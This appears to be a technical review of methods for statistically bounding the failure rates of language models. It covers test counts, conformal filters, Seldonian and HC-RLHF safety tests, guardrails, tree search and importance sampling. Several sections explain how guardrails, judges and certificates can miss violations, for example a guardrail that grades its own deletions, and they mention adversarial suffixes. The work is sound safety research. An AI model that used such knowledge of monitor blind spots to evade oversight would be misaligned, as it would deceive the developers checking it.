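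This approach requires a lot of labeling when failures are rare. If one response in 1,000 is a violation, people would have to label about 100,000 random responses to find the 100 violations needed for even a rough estimate of the judge's true positive rate. Collecting violations from elsewhere takes less work, but the judge may detect those more or less often than the ones this model produces.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

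If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and deploys the one with the best result, that version is more likely to have passed by luck than if the developer had tested only one. Suppose all 20 have a failure probability of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, so if their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each must meet the limit with δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which takes 5,989 clean tests instead of 2,995. The developer can use the same tests for every candidate, since the chance of at least one false pass is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The number of tests required grows slowly, and even a thousand candidates would need only about 9,900. Alternatively, the developer can choose one candidate first and run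 2,995 fresh tests on it.

### Can testing show very high reliability?

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when civil aircraft had to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

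In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a highly reliable system. If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

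Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failure rates measured as programmers remove bugs. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as results come in. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

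t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give the system only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to establish a median of a billion hours before the next failure.

The comparison with current models is inexact. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could reach these levels for a fast system that rarely receives input. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing. Chatbot developers can likewise run many short tests in parallel. At a tenth of a cent each, three billion tests would cost $3 million, which a large company could afford.

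At that scale, the judge becomes the main problem. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the testing software and the judge had become more important. People cannot read three billion responses. Even a judge with a false alarm rate of one in a million would flag about 3,000 acceptable responses, and if it never recognised one kind of violation, no number of tests would reveal that kind. The limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

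### Adding evidence from before the tests

The usual reply to the 1993 argument is that developers may also have evidence besides test results, such as proofs about parts of the program, experience with similar products, or records of the same software in use elsewhere. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that claims about dependability are rarely certain and that assessing them will continue to require some expert judgment.

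Turning this evidence into probabilities without overstating its strength is difficult. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask the assessor only for the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges. Many prior distributions are consistent with those answers, and their method finds the one that gives the lowest probability of future success given the test results.

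For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program's failure probability is zero or negligible, and has no view about the other 10%. The program then passes a million tests. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, the chance that it will pass the next million is at least 97.4%, compared with 50% for an observer with no prior information. But the lower bound for passing the next billion is only 90.1%, barely above the assessor's original 90%, so the million tests have hardly helped.

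This supports Littlewood and Strigini's view that combining evidence helps only modestly unless the prior evidence is very strong. They doubted that a good development process could supply such strong evidence. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next will succeed is 11/12, or about 92%. Strong prior evidence is even harder to find for a language model. Its behaviour comes from learned parameters rather than code that engineers can inspect line by line, and because its outputs are sampled randomly, its failure probability is unlikely to be exactly zero.

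Running more tests without a failure can reduce confidence in a program. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses programs whose failures may come in clusters. A long run without failures could mean that the program rarely fails, or that it fails fairly often but the tests have not yet reached a cluster. If the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor has to give increasing weight to the second explanation as the run continues.

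### Setting a filter's threshold

A developer can also use test results to adjust the system. Suppose a filter gives each response a risk score from 0 to 1 and releases only those that score at most τ. People label n responses as harmful or harmless, and h(τ) is the number of harmful ones that the filter would release. Conformal risk control chooses the largest τ for which

(h(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

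The chance that the next response is both harmful and released is then at most α. Adding 1 counts the next response as a harmful one that is released. With 999 labelled responses and α = 1%, the filter may release up to nine harmful ones.

The guarantee does not depend on how accurate the scores are, but if they are poor, the filter has to block more harmless responses to stay within the limit. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) sets out the conditions for the guarantee. The labelled and future responses must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A stricter threshold must never increase the loss, and the strictest one must always meet the limit. A filter that can block everything meets the last condition. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false statements from the output of models that read images, likewise counts an empty response as having no loss.

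The guarantee is weaker than a confidence bound. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that it holds on average over the sets of labelled responses the developer might have drawn, so a particular set may give a threshold with a risk above α. The developer can instead require an upper confidence bound on the risk to stay below α. With 999 responses and 95% confidence, the filter could then release only four harmful ones instead of nine.

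Some systems have several adjustable settings, and the risk may not consistently rise or fall as a setting changes. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to limit invented statements, which depend on one threshold. It uses a method called Learn-Then-Test to limit omissions, which depend on two thresholds. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), this method either tests each setting separately and corrects for the number of tests, or tests the settings in an order fixed in advance.

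*CORA* (2026), which filters the actions of agents that operate mobile apps, uses α to limit the average share of all proposed actions, including blocked ones, that are both harmful and carried out. The paper interprets α = 0.01 as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, but the share among actions carried out can be higher. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the filter releases 100, of which ten are harmful, those ten are 1% of the proposed actions but 10% of the actions carried out.

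A single average can also hide differences between types of action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore gives each type of field in an agent's tool calls its own threshold and risk limit. Types with few examples have to share a threshold, because the added 1 makes a low limit impossible to meet with little data. Meeting a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled examples, even if the filter releases no harmful ones.

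### C-SafeGen

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply these bounds to a language model monitored by a second model, called a guardrail. The guardrail checks the text so far at the end of each claim, usually a sentence or line. It estimates the probability that the text is safe, and the risk score is 1 minus that probability. If the risk is too high, the software deletes the claim and generates it again. If the language model keeps getting stuck, the software randomly alters the model's stored internal values to produce more varied text.

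The first theorem gives an upper limit on risk from N test responses with an average risk score of R̂. It takes the lower of two limits. One is a tighter form of Hoeffding's bound, the value b above R̂ that solves

R̂ ln(R̂/b) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/N

The other bound comes from the binomial distribution and resembles Clopper–Pearson, with δ divided by e (about 2.72) because the scores are graded. For 1,000 responses with an average score of 0.05, the theorem gives a limit of about 0.07 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.089 from the simpler Hoeffding formula. If every score is 0, the equation above gives exactly the zero-failure bound.

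The proof bounds only the average risk across responses, although the theorem as written appears to bound the risk of each response with probability 1 − δ. A low average can hide rare severe failures. A second theorem uses the Bonferroni correction to cover several settings of the system at once.

Kang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests from two standard collections, adding suffixes optimised to get past the models' safeguards. Their method had the lowest average risk of the six they compared. When the target risk was 0.10, the risk stayed below it in every setting they evaluated. Their method took about seven seconds per request, or under five when it stored the guardrail's earlier calculations. Generating ten responses and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

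These results show that the bound works for the guardrail's scores, but the same guardrail also decides which text to delete, which undermines the correction for an unreliable judge. Suppose the guardrail recognises 80% of harmful responses and the software replaces all of those with harmless ones. The guardrail considers the other 20% safe, so the measured risk could be close to zero while those responses still reach users. The correction divides the measured rate by 0.8, so a measured rate of zero stays at zero. The developer needs people, or a judge that makes different mistakes, to check a random sample of the released responses.

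Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of the guardrail and that new kinds of queries or attacks could invalidate it. The target average risk of 0.10 on deliberately hostile prompts may be a real improvement, but it is a hundred times the 0.1% limit that 2,995 tests without a failure can support.

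## Constrained training followed by a held-out safety test

A developer can also use a confidence bound to decide whether to release a model. The developer trains the model under a constraint, tests it on data not used in training, and releases it only if the upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Training aims for a low average cost, and passing the test gives a stated confidence that the model has achieved it.

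### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out the general form of this method. They called it the Seldonian framework, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user chooses a measure g, where g(θ) > 0 means that model θ behaves unacceptably, and a permitted error δ. A training algorithm a, run on data D, must then satisfy

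Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the random draw of the data, as with a confidence bound, because any particular model either meets the limit or does not.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It trains a candidate model on the first part, under a constraint stricter than the real one.
3. It uses the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for the candidate.
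4. If the bound is at most 0, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues simulated people with type 1 diabetes and let algorithms adjust the rule for setting insulin doses before meals. An ordinary learning algorithm often chose rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial rule with one to five months of data.

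Always returning "no solution found" would satisfy the guarantee, just as always refusing satisfies a limit on harmful output. Returning no solution is harmless only if there is a safe fallback, such as the patient's existing rule for insulin doses.

### Why the test needs new data

The algorithm returns an unacceptable model only if the candidate's true g is above 0 and the computed bound is at or below 0. The bound is then lower than the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds however the developer trained the candidate, because the candidate was fixed before the algorithm used the test data.

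The argument fails if the same data are used for training and testing. Training searches through a huge number of candidate networks and favours those that happen to do well on the training data, so the chosen network may appear safe only by luck. The same problem arises when a developer tests several versions and picks the best.

The stricter constraint in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to pass the safety test, so the algorithm returns "no solution found" less often. The constraint does not strengthen the guarantee.

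### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF and keeps its separate reward model R for helpfulness and cost model C for harm. The training problem is

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to mean(C) + K × sd(C) ≤ τ

where sd is the standard deviation of the costs and τ is the limit on the average cost. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and an adjustable multiplier enforces the constraint. The factor K makes the constraint pessimistic:

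K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number of held-out responses, and t_B and t_n are values from Student's t distribution for the chosen confidence. In the researchers' experiments, the factors 4 and 2 balanced safety and helpfulness well. With B = 128, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.50, so the average cost during training must be about half a standard deviation below the limit.

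After training, the candidate answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores its responses. The upper bound on the true average cost is

U = sample mean + t_n × sd/√n

and the algorithm returns the model if U ≤ τ. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0 and leaves out τ. That makes no difference when τ = 0, but with τ = −12 it would wrongly accept a model with an average cost of −5.) The theorem states that the returned model's average cost exceeds τ with probability at most δ, provided the sample mean is normally distributed.

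Suppose the held-out responses have a mean cost of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 2.0, the limit is 0, and the developer wants 95% confidence.

| Held-out responses | Margin added to the mean | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.65 × 2.0/√1,000 = 0.10 | −0.10 | Model returned |
| 100 | 1.66 × 2.0/√100 = 0.33 | +0.13 | No solution found |

The rejection means only that 100 responses are too few to tell whether the model is safe. If the true average is −0.20, the model has about a 25% chance of passing with 100 responses and about a 94% chance with 1,000.

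Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the developer might go back to the base model after a rejection. That may be a poor fallback for a chatbot. In their later work on RAD, they started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, and their cost model classified only 55% of its responses as safe.

### Comparisons with Safe RLHF

In the HC-RLHF experiments, researchers trained three small open models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) with HC-RLHF and, separately, with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The cost model classified at least 97% of the responses from each HC-RLHF model as safe. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 70% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

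These figures come from the same models that guided the training. As a more independent check, GPT-4o-mini compared responses to 100 new prompts:

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

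The researchers report a similar trend for Qwen2-1.5B without giving figures. The advantage in harmlessness is uncertain, because a gap at least as large as 46 to 29 would appear about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The methods also seem to have used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the pessimistic constraint may not explain the whole difference.

Two further experiments concern the guarantee itself. In the first, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1, each time with 1,000 training examples resampled from their data. It never returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the promised 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that training produced safe candidates without showing whether the test can stop an unsafe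 one. It is unsurprising that they all passed, since training required a margin of about half a standard deviation and a test with 4,000 responses requires only 0.02 standard deviations.

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, trained with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each setting was run only once.

### A guarantee about average learned cost

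The theorem limits only the average output of the cost model. The earlier chatbot, whose responses cost −1 in 99% of cases and +50 in the rest, has an average cost of −0.49 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. With K = 0.50, the training constraint comes to about +2.0, so training pushes the model to change. The safety test adds a much smaller margin to the average. With 4,000 responses and 90% confidence, the upper bound is about −0.39, so this chatbot would pass.

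The cost model's estimates of harm can also be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that an expert reviewed 94 responses that a Safe RLHF cost model had marked as safe and judged eight of them unsafe. HC-RLHF's cost model also lacks a fixed zero point. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the safety labels that set it in Safe RLHF and trained the cost model only on comparisons between responses, which determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but the model in the worked example would then fail the safety test.

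A developer can fix both problems within the framework, because Thomas and colleagues let the user supply any measure of harm that has an unbiased estimate. The developer can have people label the held-out responses as harmful or harmless, and require that at most 1% of the model's responses be harmful. With 4,000 labels, the model passes at 95% confidence if people find no more than 29 harmful responses. *SMC-ES* (2026) uses a guarantee of this kind for control systems. With confidence 1 − δ, there is at most a probability ε of a scenario in which the controller breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a stated reward.

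### An approximate test

Student's t-test is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed. Normality is usually a good approximation for large samples, but it can fail when rare responses have very high costs. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's responses cost 50 and the rest cost −1. The true average is +0.02, so the chatbot should fail. But a sample of 100 responses has a 13% chance of containing no severe ones. In that case, every cost is −1, the standard deviation is 0, and the chatbot passes with an upper bound of −1. The real error rate is 13% instead of the stated 5%.

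Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". They add that the label still applies when an algorithm's guarantee assumes normality but real data will be only roughly normal. The HC-RLHF theorem assumes normality, so by their standard the method is quasi-Seldonian.

Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative to the t-test. It avoids the normality assumption but requires costs with known limits and many more samples. If all costs lie between −10 and 10, a model with a sample mean of −0.20 needs about 15,000 held-out responses to pass at 95% confidence. With the t-test, it needs about 270 if the standard deviation is 2.0. In a simulated hiring example, Thomas and colleagues needed about 300,000 data points with Hoeffding's inequality before their algorithm usually returned a model, and about 10,000 with the t-test. Capping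 costs to create a limit also hides severity, since a cap of 10 makes a cost of 50 count as 10. For yes-or-no labels, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires neither the normality assumption nor a cap.

### A changing mix of prompts

HC-RLHF assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model has an average cost of −0.5 on ordinary prompts and +2.0 on hostile ones. If 10% of prompts are hostile, the overall average is −0.25 and the model meets a limit of 0. If more than 20% are hostile, the average rises above 0 and the model exceeds the limit.

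The developer can repeat the test on recent prompts. The developer can also test each type of prompt separately, since the framework allows several constraints, each with its own δ. If the average cost is within the limit for every type, it is within the limit for any mixture of them. This model would fail the test on hostile prompts, so the developer would learn of the problem before release. Separate tests do not help with new types of prompt, or if the prompts within one type become harder.

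### Trying again after a rejection

A developer whose model fails will probably retrain it and test again. Each attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. Collecting new test data every time does not solve this problem, because the developer still stops as soon as a model passes.

The developer can apply the Bonferroni correction to the planned attempts. For ten attempts at an overall confidence of 95%, each test uses δ = 0.005. In the worked example with 1,000 responses, this raises the upper bound from −0.10 to −0.04, and the model still passes.

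The developer can reuse the same test data if each rejection reveals only that the model failed. The developer could then have planned before the first test what to train after each rejection, so no candidate depends on the details of the test data. If the developer reads the failed responses and trains the model to avoid them, the next candidate does depend on those details and needs to be tested on fresh data.

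### Successors in 2026

RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, has no held-out safety test. Its training constraint is also looser than the condition it represents, because it adds up the improvements over the reference model across the distribution and ignores any deterioration. If every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, a new model with 99% of its responses at −11 and 1% at +50 has a total improvement of 10.9. That meets the minimum of 10 used in the experiments, although the worst 1% of responses, which matter most, are worse than the reference model's. Chittepu and colleagues expect such deterioration to shrink towards zero during training, and a developer could check whether it does on held-out responses.

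One version of RAD did somewhat better than Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts that neither method had trained on. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it won 28% of comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest. A version that weighted all parts of the distribution equally did no better than Safe RLHF.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit how far a new model departs from a safe one, rather than simply releasing or rejecting it. The developer starts with a model already known to be safe and a new model trained to perform better. The method caps how many times more probable any response can be than it is under the safe model. As the cap rises from very low to very high, the resulting model goes from almost matching the safe model to matching the new one. To choose the cap, the software estimates risk by reweighting past responses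 from the safe model, so a harmful response that is three times as probable under the new model counts three times. The software starts with a low cap and raises it only while the estimated risk, with a cautious adjustment, stays within the limit.

This method can offer a partial improvement where a Seldonian algorithm would return "no solution found". Like conformal risk control, it limits risk only on average over possible data sets, whereas a Seldonian test gives a stated confidence. It also assumes that the environment does not change, and it needs a safe starting model. Prinster and colleagues tested the cap on tasks such as designing biological molecules, where a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved results by avoiding wasted trials. The cap could be very restrictive for long chatbot responses. If each of 200 tokens is only 10% more probable under the new model, the whole response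 is about 190 million times more probable.

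## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 random tests. A developer who can read the model's token probabilities can learn more, because they can calculate exactly how likely any given response is. Searching through the possible responses to a prompt gives limits on the probability of failure for that prompt, and these limits are certain apart from errors by the judge. Two methods that need less computation give only estimates. Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more frequent and then corrects for the increase, while extreme-value forecasting extrapolates from the worst prompts in a sample.

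### Searching the tree of responses

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, explores this tree and keeps two running totals. B is the probability of all the responses that the judge has found to be violations, and U is the probability that is still undecided. The per-prompt failure probability must then satisfy

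B ≤ q(x) ≤ B + U

At the start B is 0 and U is 1, so the limits are 0 and 1. BEAVER repeatedly picks the most probable undecided text. If the text is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the next-token probabilities and replaces the text with versions that are one token longer, which leaves the limits unchanged. If the text is complete, the judge classifies it and BEAVER subtracts the text's probability from U. The search stops when every undecided text has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when the budget runs out.

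In Wadhwa and colleagues' worked example, a toy model answers a request to list files by typing a command. The judge rejects any command that deletes files (`rm`), changes permissions (`chmod`) or mentions the password file. The table shows the responses the judge checks before the search reaches a tolerance of 0.08.

| Response judged | Probability | Verdict | Limits on q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0 to 1 |
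| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Acceptable | 0 to 0.70 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Acceptable | 0 to 0.52 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Acceptable | 0 to 0.42 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Violation | 0.09 to 0.42 |

This takes eight runs of the model and leaves a total probability of 0.33 undecided, spread over texts that each have a probability below 0.08. The developer can tighten the limits because a response containing `rm` or `chmod` remains a violation whatever follows. BEAVER can therefore reject every response that begins with either command as soon as it appears, which raises the lower limit to 0.17 and saves three runs.

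Adding tokens never makes a text more probable, so any method that grows the tree in this way must expand every partial response whose probability is above the tolerance. BEAVER expands only those, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no such method can reach the tolerance in fewer runs. A different search order can still classify more prompts as risky or safe. On the coding prompts for Qwen3-4B, an order that favoured branches where violations had already been found classified 178 of 300 prompts, compared with 157 for BEAVER's usual order, but needed 30% more runs.

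### What BEAVER can settle

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts that combined a request with hostile instructions. They capped responses at 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for coding and toxicity. On privacy, the average gap between the limits was at most 0.043 for every model, after about 15 to 26 runs per prompt. The toxicity results were less conclusive and varied greatly by model. BEAVER found that Llama-3.3-70B had more than a 10% chance of a toxic response on 279 of 300 prompts. For Qwen3-4B, it found that the chance was above 10% on 54 prompts and at or below 10% on 142, and it could not determine which was true for the other 104.

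BEAVER was compared with a sampling method whose results are also meant to hold with certainty. The sampling method draws responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so a repeated response adds nothing to the total. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with 4.4 times fewer runs.

A developer who accepts 95% confidence can do much better than this baseline. If 29 random responses contain no violation, the zero-failure bound puts q(x) below 10%. With 32 tokens per response, that takes at most 928 runs, fewer than the average of about 1,140 that BEAVER used on coding prompts. BEAVER's advantage over ordinary testing is therefore its certainty. Its results so far mostly concern failures common enough for ordinary tests to find.

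The limits are tighter when sampling is more predictable. With a temperature of 0.7 and sampling restricted to the most probable tokens, only 9 of the 300 coding prompts remained unresolved for Qwen3-4B, compared with 144 under the standard settings. These limits apply only to those sampling settings, and anyone who downloads an open model can choose others.

### Why long responses defeat upper limits

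Suppose a model always has two equally likely choices for the next token. After ten tokens, each partial response has a probability of 1/1,024, just below the tolerance of 0.001 used for coding and toxicity. BEAVER would run the model 1,023 times and stop. If no response ends within ten tokens, there would be nothing for the judge to evaluate, so the limits would still be 0 and 1. With a tolerance of one in a billion, the search would take about a billion runs and reach only 30 tokens.

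Wadhwa and colleagues measured a less extreme version of this growth. For Qwen3-4B on coding prompts, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 but increased the number of runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126. If that trend continued, a gap of 0.001 would require more than 100 billion runs per prompt, even for 32-token responses.

Even a model that reliably refuses can be impossible to certify. The researchers also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 301 samples from the toxicity task, its reasoning ended with a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers that followed as safe. A refusal can be worded in so many ways that most versions fall below the tolerance.

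Lower limits do not have this problem. To prove that q(x) is at least one in a million, the software only has to find violations whose probabilities add up to one in a million, whereas proving that q(x) is at most 1% requires finding acceptable responses that together make up 99% of the probability. Many constraints also let the judge classify a response as a violation before it is finished, in which case every possible continuation is a violation too. The judge can't rule an unfinished response acceptable in the same way, because the next sentence could violate the constraint.

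### Sound lower limits for rare violations

Nazeri and colleagues search only for violations. Their software explores the same tree but favours branches that are fairly probable and seem likely to lead to harm. Whenever the judge flags a partial response, the software adds that response's probability to a running total and moves to another branch. The total can never exceed q(x), because it counts only violations that the model could produce, and counts each of them once. If the software predicts poorly which branches lead to harm, this lower bound will be looser than necessary but still correct.

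In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and the judge flagged any response that named one of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1.0, ordinary sampling found no violation and gave Clopper–Pearson limits of 0 and 5.2% on the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search gave a lower limit of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability could therefore be between about one in 2.4 million and one in 19. The search proves that the model can fail on this prompt, but provides little information about how often it does.

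Some of the lower limits are too small to matter in practice. For a similar prompt to the model Phi-4, the lower limit at temperature 1.0 was 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴. If q(x), the probability of a violation, were that low, repeating the prompt a billion times a day would produce one violation about every 120 years on average. A lower limit also cannot show that a model is safe, however long the search runs.

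Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, their version certified 20 as risky, while BEAVER certified 47. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a prompt counted as risky only if the probability of a violating response exceeded 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer violations.

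### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses a variant of the model that fails more often. The developer samples responses from the variant and gives each one a weight that corrects for how much more, or less, likely the variant made it. If P(y) is the probability of response y under the original model and V(y) is its probability under the variant, the estimate from N samples is

q̂(x) = (1/N) × Σ v(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/V(yᵢ)

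where v(yᵢ) is 1 if the judge finds a violation in the i-th response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a chatbot gives fraud advice in response to a particular prompt with probability 10⁻⁴, and the variant does so with probability 0.1. If the variant makes every such response 1,000 times more likely, each has a weight of 10⁻³. A sample of 500 responses from the variant will contain about 50 violations, whose weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 10⁻⁴, which matches the chatbot's true violation rate. With 500 responses from the original model, the developer would have only a 5% chance of seeing any violations.

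Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula for the accuracy of such an estimate. Rearranged, it gives the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true value, as

(1 − r + D)/(rN)

Here, r is the probability that the variant fails, and D measures how differently the two models divide their probability among the failing responses. In the example, r is 0.1, and D is 0 because the variant made every violation more likely by the same factor. The formula gives 0.9/50 = 0.018, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 550,000 responses to be as accurate.

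### Failures that the variant misses

Now suppose the chatbot also reveals a private address with probability 10⁻⁴ in response to the same prompt, so its total failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴. The variant often gives fraud advice but reveals an address only once in a million responses. A sample of 500 responses from the variant will almost certainly contain no leaked address, so the estimate will again be about 10⁻⁴, half the true value.

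The method is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, because rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. A leaked address has a weight of 10⁻⁴/10⁻⁶ = 100, so in the one run in 2,000 where it appears, it adds 100/500 = 0.2 to the estimate. The estimated failure probability is then about 20%, a thousand times too high.

In this example D is about 25,000, which makes the typical error more than 20 times the true value. The developer gets no warning of this in a typical run, because the sample contains only fraud advice, every violation in it has the same weight, and D appears to be 0. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights in a sample cannot certify coverage of failures missing from the sample.

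Importance sampling therefore does not provide an upper limit on the probability of failure. The developer could also draw responses from the original model to catch faults that importance sampling misses, but this is ordinary random testing, and it takes about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault with a probability of 10⁻⁴.

The method can support a weak lower limit. The estimate is never negative and its average does not exceed the true value, so by Markov's inequality it is at least 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower limit with 95% confidence, which would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ in a typical run here. This works even if the variant's coverage is poor, provided the developer chose the variant before drawing the sample.

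### Tests on harmful requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how often ordinary sampling finds rare failures. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and drew 10,000 responses to each. They also recorded the single response each model gives to a request when software always picks the most probable next token.

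| Model | Requests with a harmful response from the most probable tokens | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judging a model by one response per request can therefore be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the middle column but differ by ten percentage points after repeated sampling.

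Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the judge, which is another language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to about 63% of the requests, even if the model never failed. The judge's false alarms must be rarer than that for Olmo-3-7B, or the last figure in the table would be much higher, but they could be more common for models that word their refusals differently.

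The researchers then estimated the same probabilities by importance sampling, with 1,000 responses per request. The results generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. They also tried 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for both, and its advantage was larger when the fault was rarer.

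These comparisons are least informative about the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples had found no violation, since they had nothing to compare the estimate with. For one request to Phi-4, their method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². That could be accurate, or the variant could have missed the most likely way for Phi-4 to fail. The reference values are also imprecise. If a request produces ten violations in 10,000 samples, the 95% confidence interval for its violation probability runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

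### Rarer events and sampling without a variant

Finding a suitable variant can require examples of the failure, which are hard to collect when the failure is rare, but the method of Yang and colleagues doesn't need any. To get reference values, they chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. Their simplest group of events concerned whether certain tokens appear in the output. For events in that group with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the work of finding the variant.

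The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. But the larger of the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and checking whether a token appears is much easier than checking whether a response is harmful. A harmful response can also take many more forms, so the variant has more chances to miss some.

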